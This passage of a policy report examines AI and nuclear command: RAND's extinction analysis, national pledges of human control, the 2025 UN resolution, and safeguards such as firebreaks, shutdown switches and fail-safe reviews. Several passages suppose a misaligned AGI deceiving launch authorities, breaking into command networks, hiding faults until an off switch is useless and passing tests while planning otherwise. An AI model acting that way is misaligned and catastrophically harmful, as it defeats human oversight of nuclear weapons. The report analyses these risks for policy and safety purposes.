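A later RAND team of three asked a narrower question, whether AI could kill every human being. Its leader, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. They assessed only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

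Vermeer's team supposed that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. Even fires in the most fuel-rich places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer concluded that such a war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The team thought an engineered disease or powerful greenhouse gases might cause extinction, though either would be very hard for an AI to bring about.

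The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND examined three ways AI could cause nuclear weapons to be used. A government could deliberately put AI into its decision chain, an AI could deceive the people with authority to launch, or it could gain control of nuclear systems without permission. The deception might involve political messages about an enemy or false technical data.

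Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any method:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching missiles
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep working after the people who maintained it were gone

These conditions are a strong obstacle to extinction but a much weaker one to nuclear war. A faulty warning system could cause a war without having any aims or surviving the war itself, as long as people or another machine acted on its mistake. A misaligned AGI would need more than that, but it could start a war without being able to run power stations afterwards. The study therefore does not show, or claim to show, that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons.

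The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objected that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to these three methods, and argued that it could take control without killing everyone. When German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, a country of nine million surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could decide later what to do with the survivors. A reader commented below the article that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and was not offering comfort about the horrors of nuclear war.

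RAND's team had already accepted part of the criticism. The Sociable quotes the team as saying that a capable adversary might combine several methods. A disease would not have to kill almost everyone if nuclear weapons then destroyed the places where people had survived, and a small, weakened population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. These objections do not overturn the finding that nuclear weapons alone would probably not cause extinction. But extinction is far too high a threshold for a government deciding whether to connect AI to its missiles, because the risk of a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be reason enough to refuse.

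### Machine influence on human decisions

Some writers think the argument about launch authority distracts from a more likely danger. In an early version of this view, a World Economic Forum article on the RAND workshops (2018) dismissed killer robots and raised the concern that computers might lead people into devastating decisions. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke similarly consider AI used around or against nuclear weapons as well as inside their command systems.

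AI Frontiers develops this position most fully, arguing that the more governments spend on competing in AI, the less secure they feel, partly because they fear that a rival's lead could become permanent. Leaders may also badly misjudge each other's strength because what an AI model would add on a battlefield, unlike the number of warheads, is hard to measure. The essay also says that AI-generated fakes have already misled the leaders of nuclear-armed states.

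Faster weapons could then leave those leaders less time to correct a mistake. Groups under pressure tend to settle on the first ideas anyone proposes. According to the essay, American officials suggested many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban Missile Crisis and dropped them after further discussion. If they had had only minutes to decide, they might not have had time to reconsider.

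In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a 2026 RUSI essay, Leo Keay agrees that AI's influence on human thinking matters more than machine launch, but he expects much of that influence to be good. Keay ran language models through simulated crises hundreds of times, including an American-Chinese war over Taiwan in 2030. The models most often used nuclear weapons first when one side was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was in danger. They usually limited that use, and most games ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. He thinks governments could use such simulations to find out which situations tend to get out of control.

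Keay reports that exercises with people led him to similar conclusions. The material he had given the models included lessons from wargames, which weakens this confirmation. The results could also unintentionally influence leaders. A president who read that nuclear use normally stayed limited in hundreds of simulations might find it easier to order a nuclear strike, although the models' behaviour is weak evidence of how a real enemy would respond.

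AI can also improve human decisions by finding things that analysts miss. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a nuclear storage port and later in Cuba. O'Brien writes that analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the crisis in which American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that made the connection earlier might have shown the commanders how dangerous their plan was. He wants AI to help with this kind of work because he wants people to keep making the decision.

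Current evidence supports this emphasis on influence. AI already contributes to intelligence and targeting, and no government has announced that it wants a machine to order a nuclear launch.

This position answers only part of the AGI argument, however. AI Frontiers explains why a government would not give permission, but an AGI that broke into a system or deceived its operators would not need it. Keay imagines AGI as many specialised models working rather like a very large national security staff, which assumes that the models are trying to help. If they were misaligned, a leader who kept full authority and consulted them carefully could still be choosing among options designed to mislead.

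The easiest way for an AGI to reach nuclear weapons is to influence leaders, because the codes, locks and crews that stand in the way of a direct launch don't stop a deceived president. Writers who worry about influence and those who worry about AGI therefore both have good reason to want evidence that leaders can check without relying on the AI. They disagree about how hard that would be, since an AI skilled at deception could tamper with that evidence too.

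### How much weight the judgements can bear

None of these specialists has a record of correctly predicting whether states will give machines launch authority, because there have been no cases to predict. McGuire and Vaddi know how American officials think about nuclear orders, so they can say with some confidence that the present system has little use for automation. They have much less basis for judging what a frightened Russian leader would do or how an AGI would behave. They also helped make the policy they defend. Lowther and McGiffin work for an institute devoted to deterrence, and the Existential Risk Observatory exists to warn about threats to humanity.

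Opinion has also changed too quickly for the current consensus in Washington to be very reassuring. McGuire says that policymakers still did not take this risk seriously in 2021. If officials then found machine launch too odd to discuss, nobody was planning it, but they may not have considered the pressures that might make someone want it.

Numerical forecasts do not help much. Vermeer mentions estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, often between 0 and 10 per cent, but doubts that they are useful for policy. They also concern extinction rather than a government automating its launches, and either could happen without the other. The arguments for and against an American Dead Hand are about motives and technology, and include no estimate of the probability of delegation by a particular date.

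Since 1985, when Perimeter was new, the nuclear-armed states have had a combined total of about 320 years in which they could have given a machine full launch authority, and there is no confirmed case of one doing so. If the chance had been the same for every state in every year, a rough calculation shows that this record would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per cent per state per year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that upper limit, the chance that at least one of nine states would do it within ten years would be more than half.

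The true rate is probably far lower, because most of these states had little reason to automate and several had strong reasons not to. But the calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past. In those years, leaders declined to trust machines that were less capable than an AGI would be, and they didn't need those machines because their submarines were very hard to find.

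## Laws, promises and proposals to keep people in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. Their statements cover different parts of the process that leads to a launch, and none is a treaty. Most would stop a government from openly giving a machine the power to launch, but few restrict the machines that give leaders warnings and advice.

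### What each state has promised

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. According to the Arms Control Association's list of national statements, the three promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise covers the intelligence and warnings behind a launch order as well as the order itself.

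In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision, so software could still assess an attack, draw up the options and transmit the order, as long as a person chose. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for weapons systems to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than approval, because a leader can bear responsibility for a launch that nobody approved.

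In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, the US Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. A "positive" action presumably means that someone has to do something, such as turn a key, not just fail to object. The quoted principle does not cover how the president reaches those decisions.

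In May 2026 the Trump administration reported to that year's NPT conference that it would "in all cases" keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. In 2022 the Biden administration had promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The older wording seems to require a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer wording. The newer wording may, however, just be a shorter way of making the same promise.

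Machines already help inform decisions. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Admiral Correll, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. This use of AI is compatible with the American promise if analysts can check the results, but neither the promise nor Correll's statement specifies how much checking is enough.

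In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain allows for AI in its nuclear systems but promises "human political control" of the weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". France referred to the joint promise of 2022 in its report to the 2026 conference.

Russia reported to the same conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its top leaders. General Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, had been more tentative in December 2024. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because nobody had fully studied the technology. That reason could disappear as the technology improves.

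India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan has said it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. It also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing a 2024 summit document on military AI that repeats the "informing and executing" language, so on paper it has accepted the broadest formula.

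Su and colleagues reported in October 2025 that they could find no clear official position from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. Russia and India have since stated one. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly make a public promise about who controls them. North Korea's silence is more worrying, because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under orders given in advance.

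### What the promises permit

The table gives a literal reading of each formula for the launch-authority and advice routes. Governments might read their own words more strictly or more loosely.

| Promise | Machine orders or carries out a launch | Machine supplies warnings or advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | Forbidden | Allowed if people control every critical step | Political promise |
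| US report, 2026 | Forbidden | Allowed with a person in the loop | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | May not decide; could carry out a person's decision | Allowed | Political promise |
| Section 1638, 2025 act | May not carry out an order without human action | Allowed | Policy set out in a statute |
| UK strategy, 2022 | Forbidden, unless instructions given in advance count as political control | Allowed | Political promise |
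| Russian report, 2026 | May not play the decisive role | Allowed if human judgement stays decisive | Political promise |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unauthorised launch forbidden; authorised automatic launch unclear | Allowed | Political promise |
| Indian statement, 2026 | May not decide | Allowed | Political promise |
| Pakistani statements | Forbidden | Allowed if people control every critical step | Political promise |

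The biggest gap in the wording in the first column is that it leaves room for a decision made in advance. In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's American "Dead Hand", software would match an attack to a response that the president had chosen in peacetime. A government could claim that a human had made "the decision" and, if silo crews still turned keys, that humans had carried it out too. Perimeter, with its few duty officers in a bunker, would satisfy most of the wording in that column.

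The promises do even less about the other two routes, AI in conventional forces and intrusion into command networks. None was written mainly to limit AI in conventional forces, although China's wording on weapons systems might extend to them. Su and colleagues note that American policy sets a lower standard for those forces, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A promise applies only to the government that made it, not to an AI that breaks into a command network, so at most these statements imply a duty to keep the network secure.

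States may also mean different things by the same words. Su and colleagues point out that one government might equate human control with a human in the loop, and another with a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, deciding and directing forces.

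Section 1638 is the only law in the table. A president can replace the other American promises by publishing a new policy. But even in Section 1638, Congress wrote only that AI "should not" compromise the principle. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. That would have been harder to get around, because officials can interpret a policy generously but cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has forbidden them to spend. The Arms Control Association cites no defence act on human control of nuclear weapons later than the one containing Section 1638, so it is unclear whether the acts for 2026 and 2027 changed anything.

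### Why states that promise human control voted against it

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) was the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over their nuclear command systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

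The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but China, India and Pakistan) voted against it, including all three that had made the joint promise in 2022.

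France, Britain and the United States explained their vote jointly, and Russia explained its own separately, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Washington's objection to a companion resolution on military AI in general suggests one motive. The American delegation warned about an "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" for AI (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, so its position changed with the administration.

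That cannot explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed the companion resolution or abstained on it. They probably objected to something in the nuclear text. That text applies to whole command systems, while their own promise covers only "critical" actions. It also includes a request that they publish how they keep control, and it describes human control as a temporary measure on the way to abolishing their arsenals. A government could object to any of these points and still intend to keep people in charge.

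In December 2024, Russia told the UN that human control was an important constraint on military AI, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. The objection suits a state that wants no agreement, but it is partly right, because governments use these terms differently.

In separate votes, seven states also opposed the warning in the resolution's preamble about malfunctions, hallucinations and bias in AI, and eight opposed returning to the subject the following year. The resolution would have had limited force even with their support, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, including those that use the word "demands".

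The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its session beginning in autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether states have since voted on a successor resolution. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, the companion resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering of their kind. Kimball called the talks inconclusive.

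### Treaty conferences and talks with China

The 2026 NPT conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The American and Russian reports to it are therefore statements by single governments, and the two countries have not negotiated the wording.

In a conference declaration on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of them nuclear-armed, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The declaration warned about AI in early warning as well as in command and communications, so it addresses the advice route more directly than most national promises do. But all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, and the treaty does not bind states that have not joined it.

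Some non-nuclear states are uneasy about the principle of human control itself. In 2023 the United States drafted a declaration on responsible military AI that included the "informing and executing" promise, then dropped that sentence when it sought wider support. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had worried that the promise might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their concern is understandable, but the revised declaration, which gained more signatories, contains nothing on nuclear weapons.

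Before President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, the Arms Control Association urged them to begin talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. After the summit, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. It is unclear whether the dialogue covers nuclear weapons. The incident channel could still help if a runaway system caused damage that one country might otherwise mistake for an attack by the other, but diplomats would have to get the message to the officers watching the damage.

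### More time before a launch

If states stopped relying on launch on warning, people would gain more time to stop a mistaken launch than under any other proposal. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

In the earlier hypothetical case, warning staff trust a false report and need 15 minutes to correct it, but the president orders a launch at minute 13. If the president's policy were to wait until the missiles should have landed, at about minute 30, the staff would have 15 minutes to spare. Even if they never found the fault, the absence of any explosion would reveal the mistake. No other proposal works as well regardless of whether the false report comes from a broken chip, a hacker or a deceptive AGI.

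Waiting matters even more where missiles travel short distances. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. American warning crews have four to six times as long for their first assessment alone. Su and colleagues think Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But no person could meaningfully check an AI's assessment in 45 seconds, so a government in that position must either trust the AI or accept that the missile may land before people finish checking.

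States seem to be moving the other way. Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning postures are more committed to them than before. The United States suspects China of adopting one, and a retired Chinese missile officer has said that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Some analysts think that India is preparing to adopt one too, partly because it now stores missiles in sealed canisters, which let crews attach the warheads in advance.

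The main objection is that a promise to wait may make a state look vulnerable. If an enemy believes it could destroy most of the state's missiles on the ground, a promise not to fire them early makes a first strike more tempting. This matters much more for a state that depends on silos than for one with hidden submarines, unless AI helps an enemy find those too. A 2024 report published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued for putting American missiles on road vehicles in case submarines become easier to detect. Such missiles could let a president wait, but they would be expensive, and a rival might see them as a build-up and respond with its own.

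A promise to wait is also easy to reverse. Leaders could return to launch on warning during a crisis, when the extra time would be most useful, and an adversary might not know they had. But a peacetime policy of waiting would change what officers rehearse, and a president would probably find it easier to wait if staff had practised it.

### Firebreaks and off switches

Kimball also proposes automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any step towards nuclear use or escalation unless a person approved it. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to the authority to launch. People would not have to notice a mistake in time to stop a launch, because no launch would happen without approval.

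A shutdown switch is a much weaker safeguard. Su and colleagues suggest adapting one from the commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In the earlier example of a machine with launch authority, people had two minutes to intervene but needed 3 minutes 20 seconds, including one minute to send the stop order. Even with an instant switch, they would be 20 seconds late, because they would still have to realise that something was wrong and decide to act. A misaligned AGI might also conceal the problem until nobody had time to use the switch.

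One state can install a firebreak in its own forces without a rival's agreement, and that would be enough to interrupt a flash war. A trading halt, by contrast, needs an authority over both sides.

Firebreaks offer much less protection when AI advises the people who decide, because a president who believed a false warning would give the approval that the firebreak required. Kimball therefore wants to keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets and devising new strike options during a war. American planners might find the restriction on choosing targets hard to accept, since they already rely on satellite images sorted by AI. A narrower rule could let software sort images but require an analyst to confirm each target from the original picture. This would add little burden in peacetime, when planners have days to check.

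How far anyone could trust a firebreak also depends on its design. A software barrier can contain errors, and a capable intruder might disable it. Physical separation, with no cable between the systems, is harder to hack. It would also leave the normal channel open for a genuine order, which should ease commanders' fear that a safeguard might block a launch they need.

Su and colleagues propose a related ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as an uncrewed submarine that could carry a nuclear weapon while out of contact with its commanders. They think no such system is in operation yet, although Russia's Poseidon torpedo raises concerns. The ban might have to include vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a government could otherwise claim that its system was conventional. Including these vehicles would affect many more military programmes and make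 agreement much harder.

### Reviews and testing standards

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear systems to find ways in which accidents, misunderstandings or unauthorised people could lead to nuclear use. The US government ordered one in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new reviews in every nuclear-armed state because AI may undermine the assumptions behind older ones, that a system would behave largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. The organisation runs a programme to promote these reviews, but the argument does not depend on its interest in them.

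A review can find faults that would waste minutes in a crisis, though it can't add any minutes. In June 1980, NORAD could not see the false warnings that its own computers were sending to other commands. Reviewers tracing the flow of messages might have found that gap in peacetime. Today, they might find that two warnings that seem independent rely on the same AI model. But someone has to act on what reviewers find. Auditors had criticised NORAD's computers before the 1979 false alarm, but the Air Force accepted the computers anyway. Software also changes more often than the hardware that earlier reviewers examined, so a review could be out of date after the next update.

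Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch. They suggest that nuclear-armed states could agree to keep it below one in ten million per year, whatever mixture of people and software they use. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where American regulators decided in 1986 that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Regulators increasingly set a target like this and let the operator choose how to meet it.

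Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each way in which safeguards might catch or miss it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI wrongly reports an attack once a year. Backup systems miss one such error in 100, officers miss one in 50 of those that reach them, and leaders act on one in 20 of the rest. The risk of a mistaken launch is then:

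1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000 per year

That is 100 times the proposed limit. If the officers saw only what the backup systems showed them, they might miss every error the backups missed. The risk would then rise to one in 2,000, even with the same number of people in the loop. The best argument for the method is that it shows a human check can add almost nothing when the human has no independent information.

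Nobody can measure such small risks directly, which is the weakness of this approach. To confirm a rate below one in ten million per year with 95 per cent confidence, a country would need about 30 million years of operation without an accident. The estimate would have to come from guesses about each branch of the tree, and the least certain would be about how frightened people would act in a situation that has never occurred. Saltini and Pan accept that these techniques handle human and organisational failures poorly, but think the attempt would still be worthwhile. A government that could not show its risk was low would learn that a promise of human control had given it "little more than an illusion of safety".

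The method also works better for a faulty machine than for a misaligned AGI. A worn-out component fails at roughly the same rate whether or not engineers are testing it. A deceptive AGI might behave well in every test, so its test results would be weak evidence of how it would act in a crisis.

### Hotlines and rules for encounters

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Su and colleagues suggest adapting such links to crises involving AI. A hotline could help leaders understand an event sooner by letting them ask the other side what had happened.

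Direct communication between governments would help least with a false report of a massive attack. Leaders in Moscow would deny launching missiles whether or not they had done so, and an American president with six minutes to decide might learn little from the denial. It would help more after a real but ambiguous event, such as a drone straying across a border or a cyberattack by a third country. Messages also have to reach the right people. Norway gave notice of its 1995 rocket launch, but the notice never reached them.

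Rules of conduct could prevent some of these events. A 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow set procedures for dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, and Su and colleagues think similar rules could cover military AI. Such rules might restrict, for instance, how uncrewed vessels behave near another country's missile submarines. This is one of the few proposals aimed at the conventional-war route. A navy could check compliance by watching what the vessels did, without seeing their software.

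### Whether anyone could check

Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to limit the risks. The Arms Control Association would add independent audits. Reports could correct some worst-case assumptions, such as the belief in both China and the United States that the other country is already combining AI with its nuclear weapons. But a government that had automated its launches could leave that out of its reports.

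Verification is the hardest problem for all agreements about software. Kimball also proposes freezing the number of strategic missile launchers and bombers, of which the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 and China about 550. Satellites can count most of these, but satellite images cannot show whether a computer in a bunker recommends a launch or orders one. As Saltini and Pan note, there is no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Even an inspector who read the code could not be sure that it was the code in use, or that nobody would replace it the next day. The inspection might also show an adversary how to defeat the system, which gives any military a good reason to refuse.

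A state that automated its launches to deter an attack would have some reason to reveal it, since a secret threat can't deter anyone. This is only slightly reassuring, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and a government might instead automate because it distrusted its own officers and would then gain little from telling foreigners.

Some commitments are easier to check than others. Foreign inspectors might be able to confirm that a silo needs two people to turn keys, or watch an exercise in which officers reject a false warning, although a government could stage either. They would have far more trouble confirming that an intelligence summary was produced without a language model. International agreements are therefore likely to do more to keep AI from gaining launch authority than to limit its influence through advice, where it already has a role.

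National governments would do much of the work of overseeing AI advice, since they can inspect their own systems without exposing them to an enemy. Legislators could require auditors with security clearances to trace where AI enters the warnings and briefings that reach a president. Other countries would have to trust the results, but the president would know which parts of a briefing came from AI and could ask for the evidence behind them before a crisis began.
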